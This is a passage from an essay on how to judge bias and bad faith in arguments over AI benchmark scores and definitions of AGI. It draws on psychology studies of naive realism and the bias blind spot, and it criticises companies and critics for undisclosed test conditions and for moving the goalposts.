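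0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

which is only slightly above the original 20%. Now suppose that 40% of the dishonest people, but only 4% of the honest ones, would secretly change a criterion after seeing a result. Someone caught doing that has about a 71% chance of being dishonest. These percentages are invented, but the comparison holds whenever honest people often choose convenient definitions and rarely change a criterion in secret.

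### How readily people see bias in opponents

People tend to blame their opponents on weak evidence. One reason is *naive realism*, the assumption that one's own view is the objective truth, which makes anyone who disagrees seem ignorant or biased. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, add that people rarely consider what information they may be missing. In their experiment, 1,261 people responded to a hypothetical scenario, some with full information and others with about half of it. Most readers of AI test scores are like the second group because they see a headline number without the test conditions.

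People are much worse at noticing bias in themselves than in others. *I AM Being Fair* describes three studies of this. In the first, people thought their own view of a conflict was fair and saw those who disagreed as biased. In the second, the experimenters led participants to favour people they liked, and the participants still said that liking had not influenced them. In the third, participants heard an explanation of this bias and were supposed to correct for it, but failed.

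Pronin, in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, attributes part of the blind spot to people looking inward for signs of bias, although bias usually works without their noticing it. When an executive or a critic sincerely reports feeling no bias, the report is therefore little evidence either way.

Seeing opponents as biased also makes conflicts worse. In *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, Kennedy and Pronin (2008) prompted people to see their adversaries as biased, and those people responded more aggressively. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the perception themselves. Kennedy and Pronin describe a spiral in which each side's aggressive response makes the other side see it as even more biased.

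*People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* reports that partisans are more inclined to doubt their opponents' intelligence than their morals. In AI disputes, accusations of "denial" often imply a lack of intelligence, while accusations of "hype" more often imply dishonesty.

Strong moral views probably make compromise harder. In two studies of partisans, one on abortion and one on politics, *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* found that people exaggerated their differences with opponents, especially over the values most central to their own side. A carer who thinks a definition of AGI demeans unpaid work may therefore underestimate how much its supporters care about such work. Ana and Ben could compromise on a success rate between 50% and 80%, but changing the cut-off wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to what the definition counts.

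These studies are about politics and personal conflicts, so they don't show how strong the effects are among people arguing over AI. They also don't show that accusations of bias are usually false, since the accused may well be biased. The forecasters who spent weeks debating AI risk could summarise their opponents' arguments well, which suggests people can at least learn to understand the other side.

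### Conduct that deserves criticism

It is fairer to judge people by how they use a definition than by which one they choose. Hiding test conditions is a clear fault, because readers then can't tell what a score means. Branford and Kraft describe two cases. In the first, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, and the two organisations agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. In the second, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

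Using several models without saying so is the worse of the two cases. It makes a set of scores misleading, because no single model achieved all of them. The secrecy about FrontierMath doesn't show that o3's score was wrong, but it kept readers from knowing they had a reason to check it. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor was a smaller fault still, because a footnote disclosed the different harness.

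Using two definitions at once is also misleading. A company might tell investors that it has built AGI because its model beats people at many tasks, then tell a regulator that it hasn't because the model can't do every job. A critic might dismiss a model for lacking one human ability, then claim to have meant superhuman performance all along once the model gains it. It helps to ask for a single definition and apply it to both statements. This can also show that the statements are consistent. Anthropic's two statements about its research threshold in November seemed inconsistent, but both followed from a policy that covered observed and expected progress.

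*Moving the goalposts* means changing a criterion because of who has met it. Revising a bad test can look very similar. Suppose a critic says in January that scoring 90% on a 300-question exam would show general ability. In June a model gets 276 right, or 92%. The critic then discovers that 100 of the questions had leaked and that the model got all of those right. It scored 88% on the other 200.

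An honest critic would say that the model passed the original test, that the leak made the test unreliable, and that a score of 90% on fresh questions would still be enough. The leak would be a flaw in the test whatever the model scored, and the model's supporters can check whether it happened. A critic who instead says that exams never showed anything has moved the goalposts, unless they can show they said so before June.

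Supporters of AI can move the goalposts too, by lowering the standard. When Jensen Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, he didn't mention the definition he had given in March. He may have had a good reason to drop that definition, but others could judge the reason only if he gave it.

Critics can object to a bad practice without accusing anyone of lying. A company may publish its most flattering score just because every competitor does. A journalist could tell OpenAI that the change of harness belonged in the table itself, and the company could fix that without anyone having to prove that it meant to deceive.
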